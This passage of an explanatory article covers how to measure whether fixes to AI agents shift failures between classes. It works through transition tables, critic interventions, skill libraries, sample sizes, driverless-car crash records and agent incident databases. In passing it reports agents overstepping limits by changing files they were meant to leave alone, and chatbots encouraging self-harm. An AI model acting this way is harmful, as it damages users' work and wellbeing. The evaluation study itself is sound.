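Ranaldi and colleagues also assigned each failed run to one of five classes, such as wrong output or reaching the limit of 30 steps. Wrong output was the largest class for the stronger models, while reaching the limit was the largest for the smallest models, at up to 43% of failures for EuroLLM-9B, the weakest. This pattern might suggest, but doesn't establish, that better models get past the limit and then make mistakes that weaker models never had a chance to make.

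The share effect alone could produce this pattern, so the rates are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, declared 88% of tasks finished and produced a correct result on 59.3%. EuroLLM-9B declared 35% finished and produced a correct result on 21.5%. If both models declared every correct run finished, Gemini declared a wrong result finished on about 29% of all tasks and EuroLLM on about 14%. These errors made up about 33% of the tasks Gemini declared finished and 39% of those EuroLLM declared finished. The stronger model made more of these errors per task but fewer per finished task, as one would expect from unmasking.

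Even this pattern is uncertain. If some correct runs reached the limit without declaring that they had finished, the rates per task could be as high as 39% for Gemini and 35% for EuroLLM, so the order could reverse. The labels also obscure some overlap between failure classes. EuroLLM reached the limit on 58% of tasks, but only about 38% of its tasks were labeled step-limit failures. Successful runs explain at most 10.8 percentage points of the gap, so at least 9% of its tasks reached the limit but received a different failure label.

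More fundamentally, step-limit failures are not the only difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and EuroLLM-9B. Gemini 3.1 Pro also sends far fewer malformed actions (0.4 per task against 5.1) and is less likely to change files it should leave alone. Any of these differences could affect how often it produces a wrong output.

An experiment that changed only the step limit comes closer to removing one class of failure. Ranaldi and colleagues reran six of the models with limits from 10 to 50 steps and measured how often the models completed a task correctly without altering unrelated files.

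| Model | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2% | 24.1% | 26.0% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 5.2% | 10.8% | 11.9% |

The 10-step limit clearly stopped many runs that would have succeeded. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 steps helped much less, which Ranaldi and colleagues attribute to agents spending the extra steps on repeated inspections and unproductive edits. EuroLLM gained only 1.1 percentage points, although about 38% of its tasks had failed by reaching the step limit. If the higher limit had eliminated step-limit failures, nearly all of those tasks would have failed in other ways, giving a replacement fraction of about 0.97.

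The success rates do not show whether that happened. Some runs may have finished with a wrong output, which would be unmasking. Others may have continued until they reached the new limit, in which case the fix did not remove their failure class. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats runs that reach its 20-step limit as "censored", meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known. Treating WorldBench's unfinished runs at step 30 as censored, then classifying how they ended by step 50, would separate the two possibilities.

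## Measuring a fix before and after

Comparing success rates before and after a fix shows the net change in successful runs. To find out whether failures moved from one class to another, an evaluator has to record how each task ended with and without the fix.

### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator runs the same tasks before and after the fix and keeps everything else the same, including the model, the tools, the step limit and the grading program. Some of the tasks should be ones the agent already solves, because otherwise the test cannot show what the fix breaks. The evaluator also finalizes the list of failure classes before looking at any results.

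Language-model agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, so each task needs several runs with the fix and several without it. Alternating between the two conditions helps because a slow outside service then affects both. *AgentRewind* (2026), a paper on recovering from mistakes in long tasks, averages the runs of each of its 82 tasks before comparing conditions. Treating five runs of one task as five separate tasks would make chance differences look significant too easily.

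A second set of runs without the fix is also worth doing. The two sets without the fix differ only by chance, so comparing them shows how many tasks change outcome when the agent stays the same.

Labellers then classify all the failures in mixed order, without knowing whether each one occurred before or after the fix. The logs can reveal this, for instance if the fix adds a warning message, so researchers should remove such text first.

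### A transition table for 200 tasks

Suppose a developer tests a coding agent on the same 200 tasks before and after adding a tool that prevents badly formed commands. The rows of this invented table group the tasks by how they ended before the fix, and the columns by how they ended after it.

| Before the fix | After: success | After: bad command | After: wrong file | After: out of steps | Total before |
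|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 102 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 110 |
| Bad command | 30 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 50 |
| Wrong file | 4 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 30 |
| Out of steps | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Total after | 138 | 4 | 43 | 15 | 200 |

Of the 50 tasks that used to end in a bad command, 30 now succeed, 4 still fail in the same way and 16 fail differently. Eight tasks that used to succeed now fail. Bad commands fell by 46, while failures in the other two classes rose from 40 to 58 in total, so the replacement fraction is 18/46, or about 0.39. The rise of 18 is the 16 tasks that now fail differently plus the 8 that used to succeed, minus 6 tasks from the other two classes that now succeed.

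The 16 tasks are probably cases of unmasking. The 8 may be induced failures, or they may have failed by chance. Suppose that when the developer reran the agent without the fix, 9 of the 110 successful tasks failed and 9 of the failed ones succeeded, including 5 that had ended in a bad command. Chance alone could then explain the 8 broken tasks, and about 5 of the 30 repaired tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt without the fix.

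McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the tasks that switched between success and failure. Here 36 improved and 8 got worse. If the fix had no effect, each of these 44 tasks would have been equally likely to switch in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 40,000 comparisons. Real results are often much less clear. In *ChromaFlow* (2026), a new agent configuration failed 6 of 53 tasks that the old one had solved, and solved 4 that the old one had failed. Both configurations solved 23 of the remaining tasks and failed 20. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 about 75% of the time.

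With several runs per task, the evaluator can pair each run without the fix to a run with it, then divide the counts by the number of pairs per task. The totals will be right, but chance still inflates the numbers of repaired and broken tasks. For example, a task with a 50% chance of success in both conditions will appear broken in a quarter of the pairs and repaired in another quarter.

### When corrections do more harm than good

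*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller table that records only success and failure. In this study, described earlier, a second model called a critic corrects an agent partway through a task. On one set of 100 questions, an agent built on the model Qwen-3-8B gave these results.

| | Failed with critic | Succeeded with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Failed without critic | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
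| Succeeded without critic | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

Let p be the failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that the critic recovers, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. Recoveries then make up p × r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p) × d, so

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In the example, p is 42/100, r is 7/42 and d is 11/58. The change is 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04, a loss of four percentage points. Rearranging the formula shows that a critic helps only if

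p > d / (r + d).

The threshold here is about 53%, well above the agent's failure rate of 42%. When an agent rarely fails, a critic can rescue only a few failing runs but could spoil many successful ones.

The critic in these experiments was a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier agent runs. It predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94, which means it would rate a random failing case as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues tried each method with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence, for a total of four variants.

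They tested three models on HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining facts), GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks in a simulation). Most figures below are averages over three runs.

| Test | Model | Success without critic | Success with critic, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
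| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.0% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

Even with the best variant, MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA, which is clearly too much to be chance. The smaller losses on GAIA are less certain, because running 30 tasks three times can reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

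All the disruptions in the paper's analysis occurred in runs where the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one run, the question was which star of "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2". The agent had the correct answer at once, but the critic interrupted it. The agent then began to search, which triggered more interruptions, and it ran out of steps without answering.

The counts of recoveries and disruptions need more caution than the success rates. For MiniMax-M2.1, the paper's pooled figures for HotPotQA and GAIA are 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions. These nearly cancel out, so they cannot explain losses of 26 to 30 points. Chance also affects the counts. In two separate analyses, choosing the better of two completed HotPotQA runs would raise Qwen's success rate by about 5 and 11 points. If neither run had a critic, then 5 to 11 tasks in every 100 change from success to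 failure on a simple rerun, and as many change from failure to success. The 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries in the example could therefore be mostly chance.

### The ALFWorld pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic. In their own pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed about 89% of the time without a critic, and they estimated r at 12% and d at 56%. The threshold is therefore

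0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82,

and since 89% is above 82%, the critic should help. With the unrounded failure rate of 89.3%, the formula gives a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 points, which matches the improvement they reported for the pilot.

This match does not test the theory, because the threshold rule is a rearrangement of the formula for the change in success, and the two always agree when they use the same runs. A critic that did nothing would also, on average, produce a threshold equal to the failure rate, because chance recoveries and disruptions would balance. The important question is whether 82% is reliably different from 89%.

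The published percentages are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three runs each), with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. By McNemar's test, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, even if all 150 runs were independent. The estimate of d is based on only 16 successful runs.

A better test compares the pilot with the results on all 202 tasks. For Qwen, the pilot correctly predicted that undoing the last action would raise success, but the gain was only 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the variant, compared with 4.7 in the pilot. Adding a warning produced the largest gain, 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat this gain as directional evidence because the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about four points or more.

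### Which failures the fix produced

A table that records only success and failure cannot show whether failures moved between classes. If a critic stops an agent from giving a wrong answer but the agent then gives no answer, the run counts as a failure with or without the critic. Vasudev and colleagues do give one figure for a class of failure, reporting that the share of HotPotQA questions MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

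Averaged over the four variants, MiniMax-M2.1 failed on about 63% of questions with the critic and 36% without it. If the 46.1% is also an average over the variants, wrong answers fell from about 33% of questions to 17% with the critic, while missing answers rose by about 43 points. That gives a rough replacement fraction of 2.7, a clear net harm.

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, tested "skills", written instructions that developers add to an agent for particular kinds of work, and sorted the tasks that broke by mechanism. They ran three agents on 94 questions about financial documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks, once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries. In total, the libraries turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, so losses cancelled 59% of the gains. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the financial questions, the three libraries repaired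 10, 11 and 12 tasks but broke 2, 4 and 7 respectively, so the library with the fewest repairs had the largest net gain.

In 59 of the 81 newly broken financial tasks, a skill led the agent to use the wrong input. One task was to find the difference between public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent found 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With skills, it again subtracted correctly but used 949 for 1934, so it answered 542.

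These labels are weaker evidence than the counts of passes and failures. One author assigned all of them by comparing each task's runs with and without skills, and so knew which runs used skills. Tank and Nama also ran each task only once per condition, so an unknown number of the 324 broken tasks would have failed on a plain rerun.

Some of the broken tasks were grading errors rather than agent failures. In one spreadsheet task, the agent wrote a correct formula both with and without skills, but with skills it used a function that the grading program could not calculate, so its score fell from nine cells out of nine to zero. The paper attributes 32 of the 243 broken spreadsheet tasks to the grader. Recalculating the failing formulas from runs with skills showed that 226 were correct, which raised one library's success rate from 66.6% to 79.1%. Comparing that corrected rate with the original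 65.8% for runs without skills would wrongly credit the skills with the improvement in grading.

Cemri and colleagues also tried fixes while developing the MAST taxonomy. On 200 maths exercises, they gave a pair of agents a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer, or replaced the pair with a solver, a coder and a verifier. In ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, they tightened the role descriptions or let work return to earlier stages. They reported a gain of 15.6% for ChatDev, but concluded that such simple changes do not make these systems reliable.

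A language model counted the failures in each MAST mode before and after the changes. These counts show which modes became more common, but not whether the added failures came from tasks that used to fail in another way or tasks that used to succeed. The structural changes also create more opportunities for some failures. A third agent adds handoffs where information can be lost, and a team that can return to earlier stages has more chances to repeat itself. Either failure could therefore become more frequent per task even if each handoff or repeated stage is as reliable as before.

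### Other explanations for a change

Companies often compare failures in ordinary use before and after a release, but users may also change what they ask for between the two measurements. Suppose an agent makes planning errors in 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If users trust the improved agent more and raise the share of hard tasks from 20% to 50%, its planning errors rise from 5.6% to 11% of tasks, even though it plans as well as before. Comparing error rates separately for easy and hard tasks would show that the rise came from the change in tasks.

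A model update released with the fix can hide harm the fix causes. In the invented figures below, the fix adds ten planning errors per 1,000 tasks with both the old model and the updated one.

| Planning errors per 1,000 tasks | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 20 | 30 |

A company that compares only the old system (40) with the new one (30) would conclude that the fix reduced planning errors. It would have to test at least one of the two missing combinations to learn that this conclusion is wrong.

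Testing a repair only on tasks that have just failed can overstate its benefit because of regression to the mean. Some of those tasks failed through bad luck and will succeed if the agent tries again. An agent with a 30% chance of success on every attempt would succeed on about 66% of its failed tasks within three retries, without any repair. *AgentTether* (2026), which tests a repair method only on tasks that failed at first, therefore compares it with rerunning the agent up to three times without feedback. That comparison accounts for luck, but a test that leaves out previously successful tasks cannot show whether the repair would cause the agent to fail at them.

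Unguided reruns of a failed task can be hard to beat. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gave teams of agents three attempts at tasks they had failed. Having the system reflect on its failure, or having a critic comment on it, repaired fewer tasks than unguided reruns in all six comparisons, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Intervening at a suspicious point in the run beat unguided reruns in all three agent systems, so a repair can help more than another attempt alone.

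A similar comparison can separate the effect of revising an answer from the effect of solving the problem again. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), a second pass by another model raised accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 61.6% to 79.3% for one pair of models. Solving the questions again accounted for 14.6 points of the gain. The content of the first answer added 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

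### How many runs are enough

Rare failure classes need far more runs than overall success rates. If a fix raises the rate of a class from a to b, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power). Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% therefore requires 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per condition.

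| Rate before | Rate after | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,700 |

With 200 runs per condition, an evaluator would detect a rise from 2% to 4% only about one time in five. Finding no significant increase in a rare class of failure is therefore weak evidence that the class did not grow. A paired test needs fewer runs if the same tasks tend to fail in both conditions. Running 228 tasks five times each gives as many runs as running 1,140 tasks once, but if the fix harms only certain kinds of task, a wider range of tasks is more useful than more repeats.

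Very small samples can hide large effects. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) compares ways of repairing 27 small programs for AI chips, and treats its non-significant differences as showing only a direction. McNemar's test needs at least six cases to change outcome to reach the 5% level, and if only six change, they must all change in the same direction.

Testing more failure classes makes a false positive more likely. If the fix affected none of 20 classes, independent tests at the 5% level would still flag at least one about 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Tank and Nama made 18 comparisons between agents with and without skills. Five were significant at the 5% level, but only three remained significant after the correction, all for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

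Vasudev and colleagues use Holm's method, which is less strict overall than the Bonferroni correction but sets the same limit for the smallest p-value. With four variants, that limit is 1.25%. Their best ALFWorld result had a p-value of 1.4%, which is above the limit even though it came from a one-sided test for improvement.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of runs needed. With ten failure classes and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in one class takes about 1,930 runs per condition instead of 1,140. An evaluator can limit this increase by naming in advance the few classes the fix is most likely to affect, and using a fresh set of tasks to test any other class that appears to grow.

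## Comparing error shares across systems

A developer testing a fix can run the same tasks with and without it. But someone comparing driverless cars with human drivers, or one company's agent with another's, usually has to use lists of failures that different people compiled for different purposes. Before comparing the error shares in two such lists, an analyst has to match them on failure classes, reporting threshold, task mix, time period, exposure and who wrote the reports.

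Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend starting from a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts and over what period. When comparing error shares, equal exposure means that both systems had similar opportunities to fail in each of the listed ways. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete the wrong one, so its other failures make up a larger share of its errors even if it is no worse at avoiding them.

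A comparison of error shares needs to account for the threshold for failure and for who recorded the failures. *UniACE* (2026) analyses agents' failures on several tests. On one of them, which scores each task from 1 to 5, it counts any score below 3 as a failure. Raising the cut-off to 4 would add mediocre results, which may have different causes from the very poor ones. Who recorded the failures matters because people record the ones they are in a position to see, as the contrast between research papers and GitHub reports showed.

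### Standardising the task mix

Suppose two agents behave identically on any given type of task. On coding tasks, each acts on the wrong target 2% of the time and misreads its instructions 8% of the time. On browsing tasks, the figures are 10% and 2%. Users give one agent mostly coding tasks and the other mostly browsing tasks.

| Task mix | Wrong target, per 100 tasks | Misreading, per 100 tasks | Wrong target's share of failures |
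|---|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% browsing | 3.6 | 6.8 | 35% |
| 20% coding, 80% browsing | 8.4 | 3.2 | 72% |
| 50% of each (common mix) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 55% |

Wrong-target errors make up 35% of the first agent's failures and 72% of the second's because the agents were given different mixes of tasks. The raw shares would wrongly suggest that the second agent has a special problem with wrong targets. To standardise them, an analyst calculates each agent's failure rates separately for coding and browsing, applies those rates to the same mix of tasks, and then works out the shares. The share is then 55% for both agents.

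The method needs rates for each type of task. Wrong targets cause 20% of failures in coding and 83% in browsing. A simple average of those shares is 52%, but it doesn't account for browsing tasks failing more often. An analyst who doesn't know how many tasks each agent attempted can still compare shares within coding and within browsing. These two agents have identical shares in each.

When agents have different error rates, the choice of common task mix can decide which one looks worse. Suppose a third agent misreads as often as the other two but acts on the wrong target in 5% of coding tasks and 6% of browsing tasks. On a mix with 80% coding, wrong targets make up 43% of its failures, compared with 35% for the others. On a mix with 80% browsing, the figures are 64% and 72%. An analyst should publish the rates for each task type along with the standardised share.

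Published failure profiles often combine different types of tasks in very unequal amounts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) covers 3,132 agent runs, of which 2,146 were operating-system tasks and only 84 were database tasks. Operating-system tasks accounted for 64% of failures, so the pooled profile mostly describes them. For one of the two models, called GPT-5-mini in the paper's text and GPT-4o-mini in a caption, memory limitations caused 18.3% of failures overall but none on database tasks. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) also found that the failures of data-analysis agents vary substantially between domains. Modelling failures were most prominent in loan data, where the files were simple but the calculations were hard.

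### Crash types of automated cars and human drivers

In the single-author preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tried to make all these things equal for automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers. Jang examined whether the two have different mixes of crash types, given that a crash has happened. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so Jang could include every company that reports crashes to NHTSA under a federal order, even those that don't publish how far their cars drive. The data on human drivers come from a national sample of police-reported crashes.

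The federal files contained 3,773 filings. Jang kept the latest version of each, removed crashes in parking lots and those without confirmation that the automated system was on, and merged reports of the same crash, which left 2,668 incidents. After reading the companies' written accounts, Jang excluded another 218, mostly because the system had not been driving at the moment of impact. Limiting the remaining 2,450 incidents to 2021 through 2024, the years for which both sources have data, removed about two thirds of them and left 828.

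A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each account and assigned one of the crash types that federal statisticians use. Everything on the automated side then had to meet a threshold similar to that of the police sample, because companies must report bumps that no driver would mention to the police. Jang used two definitions of a reportable crash:

- a severity floor, which requires at least a suspected minor injury, a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle
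- a written rubric, with which the language model judges whether a reasonable person involved would have reported the crash to the police, answering yes, maybe or no

Of the 828 incidents, 243 meet the severity floor. The rubric includes 230 if only "yes" counts and 295 if "maybe" counts too. Neither definition matches what police record, so Jang claims a difference between automated and human-driven cars only if it appears under both. The difference must also hold under three ways of treating tows, two definitions of "driverless", and a reweighting of the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars operate. The reweighting serves the same purpose as the common task mix above.

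Two differences passed. The share of single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically left across oncoming traffic, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. These ranges use the broader definition of driverless, and both differences were larger under the narrower one.

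This rule protects against choosing a convenient threshold, but every version of the test uses crash types assigned by the same model. Where Jang could check those labels against other fields in the reports, 74% were correct. The single-vehicle finding holds up well despite these errors, because the model found all 59 single-vehicle crashes that those fields identify and wrongly added some others. Correcting its mistakes therefore makes the automated share even smaller.

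The turn-across-path finding is less certain because no other data field identifies these crashes directly. Jang calculated that the model would have to miss more than half of them for missed crashes alone to explain the difference. Jang also checked the finding by counting every crash with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, which must overstate the automated total. The automated share was still only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share, but it rose to 1.24 times when the human crashes were reweighted to equalize driving conditions. The finding therefore depends on the model's labels when driving conditions are equal.

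Jang also calculated the ratio of striking to struck vehicles in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, since each such crash normally has one of each. For driverless cars in crashes above the severity floor, it was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Excluding the dominant operator's cars, the ratio was similar, at 0.143, but the interval was wider, from 0 to 0.45.

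The method uses how often a car is struck to measure how much it is on the road. If automated cars brake abruptly, other drivers will hit them more often and the ratio will look too favourable. Jang found no sign of this, because automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This is weak evidence, since a car hit while still braking would count as moving.

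### Four traps in the crash records

The severity floor counts a tow as a sign of serious damage, but fleet operators also tow cars that have lost a sensor or cannot resume driving themselves. In the full set of 2,450 incidents, tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and removed the other vehicle in 159. When any tow counted, reversing crashes made up a share of crashes 10.3 times as large for automated cars as for human drivers, and the ratio for sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way was 2.2. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34. The operators' towing practices could have been mistaken for two new weaknesses in the driving software.

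Empty cars distort comparisons of crash severity. About 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. In Jang's comparison, 28.1% of driverless crashes caused an injury, against 65.6% of human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 43.8%. This reduces the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars explain about 42% of the original gap. Fewer injuries in empty cars are a real benefit, but they are not evidence that the software avoids violent collisions. The adjustment is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may travel on different routes and at different times than cars driving to their next pickup.

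Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a car with no one at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" gives 456 incidents, but 455 are Waymo's, so the results would not represent driverless cars in general. Adding remote operators gives 576 incidents, 121 of them from other companies, but a person may have been steering some of those cars remotely. Jang reports results under both definitions.

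Finally, the companies write the crash accounts themselves, and their wording can mislead. Jang's prompt instructed the language model to decide which vehicle did the striking only from the point of contact, not from fault. In 26 crashes the recorded contact areas showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7. Relying on the model would have lowered the automated cars' striking share from 10.7% to 4.1%, so Jang used the contact areas for the rear-end result.

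Omissions in the written accounts have a similar effect. The rubric classed 46% of crashes that had a named police agency as not reportable because the account never mentioned the police. It also missed 18% of airbag deployments because the account left them out. The model changed its label in about 18% of tests where Jang added or removed a fact that is irrelevant under the rubric. Jang checked the rubric using such edits, other fields in the reports and totals published by an insurance institute, but did not compare its labels with labels from human readers.

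### Why a smaller share can hide any rate

Jang says that the composition of crashes cannot show whether automated cars crash more or less often than people. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles, of which 2 involve a single vehicle. Over the same distance, one automated fleet has 4 crashes, 0.4 of them single-vehicle, and another has 20, with 2 single-vehicle. In both fleets, single-vehicle crashes are 10% of the total, half the human share. The first fleet has single-vehicle crashes at a fifth of the human rate, while the second has them at the same rate as humans and has a lower share only because it has more than twice as many crashes of other kinds.

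The ratio of two systems' failure rates for one class equals the ratio of that class's shares multiplied by the ratio of the systems' total failure rates. Jang's figures give only the ratio of shares, so the ratio of total failure rates has to come from studies of crashes per mile. A replacement fraction also depends on total failure rates, so nobody can calculate it from shares alone.

### Human error in unmanned aircraft

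The same difficulties affected an earlier attempt to learn what happens when automation takes over part of a pilot's job. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) reviewed US military accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration.

| Aircraft | How it lands | Accidents | Involving human factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | Pilot standing beside the runway | 32 | 15 (47%) |
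| Shadow (Army) | Automated landing system | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| Pioneer (Navy) | Pilot watching from outside | 239 | 68 (28%) |
| Predator (Air Force) | Pilot in a ground station, using a camera | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | Pre-programmed | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The report's abstract gives the highest share as 68%, but the main text gives 67%, which matches 8 out of 12. The conclusion attributes 67% of Shadow accidents at least partly to aircraft failures, although the chart for Shadow shows 42%. The 67% figure evidently includes failures of the automated landing system, which the chart lists separately. Counting those as aircraft failures thus raises the share by 25 percentage points.

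Hunter and Shadow come closest to a comparison of aircraft with and without automated landing. Hunter's pilot watches the aircraft from the ground and steers with a controller like a hobbyist's, so left and right reverse when it flies towards him. Landing errors contributed to 7 of Hunter's 32 accidents, and take-off errors to another 3. Shadow uses a launcher and an automated landing system, and had no accidents of either kind. Removing those ten accidents from Hunter's record would leave human factors in 5 of 22, or 23%, almost the same as Shadow's 21%.

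Failures of Shadow's automated landing system contributed to 6 of its 24 accidents (25%), and landing errors by Hunter's pilots contributed to 22% of Hunter's. Williams gives no number of flights for either aircraft, so these shares can't show whether automation made landing failures less frequent or only replaced pilot errors with system failures. If Hunter had flown 3,200 times and Shadow 2,400, their landings would have failed about equally often. If Shadow had instead flown 24,000 times, its automated landings would have failed about a ninth as often as Hunter's manual ones.

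One Shadow mission shows how an automation failure can lead to human error. The landing system failed and damaged an aircraft, and the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. The aircraft's antenna was broken, so it never received the command, which stayed in the ground station's queue. The same station then took control of a second Shadow as it came in to land and sent it the waiting command, causing it to crash. Williams attributed the crash to the crew skipping checklist items and the display not showing that the command was still pending, so it counts as a human-factors accident.

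The highest and lowest shares in the table differ in more than the type of control. The Air Force data include only the most serious class of accident, which required at least $1 million in damage if classed by equipment damage, while the Army's classes go down to $2,000. The Navy's records begin in 1986 and the Air Force's in 1999. Williams often had only a one-sentence description of an accident, and decided the cause from stated factors, the opinions of safety staff and personal judgement. Williams put mistakes by maintenance crews in a separate class, but counted a software bug that set a Global Hawk's taxi speed to 155 knots as human factors because the mission planning was complicated.

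Williams concluded that each aircraft's interface produced its own kinds of human error, and declined to pool the five aircraft. Other analysts did pool unmanned aircraft, and their estimates of how many accidents involved human error varied widely. According to Aviation Today (2005), a US Defense Department study put the share at 17%, other studies put it between 34% and 51%, and an Air Force study of 221 accidents found human factors in 60.2%. Someone comparing one of the lower figures with a later one of 60% could report a large shift towards human error that came only from different definitions.

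### What companies disclose about agents

Analysts of software agents have less data than Jang or Williams did. Automated-car companies must file a form for each crash, but most companies can choose whether to disclose an agent's failure and what to say about it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases depend on the media and so contain too many cases from large English-speaking companies. If a database lists more failures for one company, the main reason may be that journalists write about that company more often.

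Differences in how incidents became public can even look like an effect of autonomy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action, and among these the share with real harm rose from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. But most records about assistants came from security researchers who demonstrated a weakness without hurting anyone, while most of those about fully autonomous agents came from attacks or accidents in actual use. The last column below standardises the published counts so that each group has the same mix of disclosure routes.

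| Autonomy | Records | With real harm | With real harm, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 23% |
| Needs approval for consequential actions | 25 | 8% | 28% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 22% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 32% |

Most of the steep rise disappears. The 28% is based on only two harmful cases, so the order of the groups means little. Kumar and colleagues standardised their full catalogue and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, again with no steady rise. They warn that the records cannot show an effect of autonomy in either direction, because nobody knows how many agents of each kind were running. One website run by an independent researcher supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm. Excluding it raises the overall share with harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

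Counting each record once creates another problem, because some records cover far more instances than others. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 database entries for 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 separate instances, nearly all from a few entries that summarised many conversations.

The most direct limit on comparing error shares is that incident disclosures often don't fully explain the cause. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days, so a comparison of recent months would also miss incidents that companies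 had not yet announced.

Root causes are fully known for about 14 of the 59 incidents. Suppose 7 of those 14 were operator errors. If nothing useful about the cause can be learned from the other 45 disclosures, operator error could account for anywhere from 12% to 88% of the incidents. If the unexplained cases resemble the explained ones, the share is 50%, but companies may be more willing to explain a failure when it was a customer's mistake.

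According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a full description of an agent in a security incident could require details such as its permissions, memory, tools and their versions, connections to other agents, and action log. An analyst would need much of this to tell whether two agents had the same opportunities to fail. All 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry list the agent's access to tools as unknown.

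New laws will fill only part of this gap. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply only to a few leading developers and to extreme events, and do not require public disclosure either. Regulators may eventually use these reports to compare agents, but outside researchers will still depend on what companies and journalists publish.

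## Evidence from cars without human drivers

Driverless taxis are the largest natural test of removing operator error, because researchers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same cities. Much of the early optimism about the result came from NHTSA's figure that 94% of crashes are attributable to the driver.

### How NHTSA arrived at 94%

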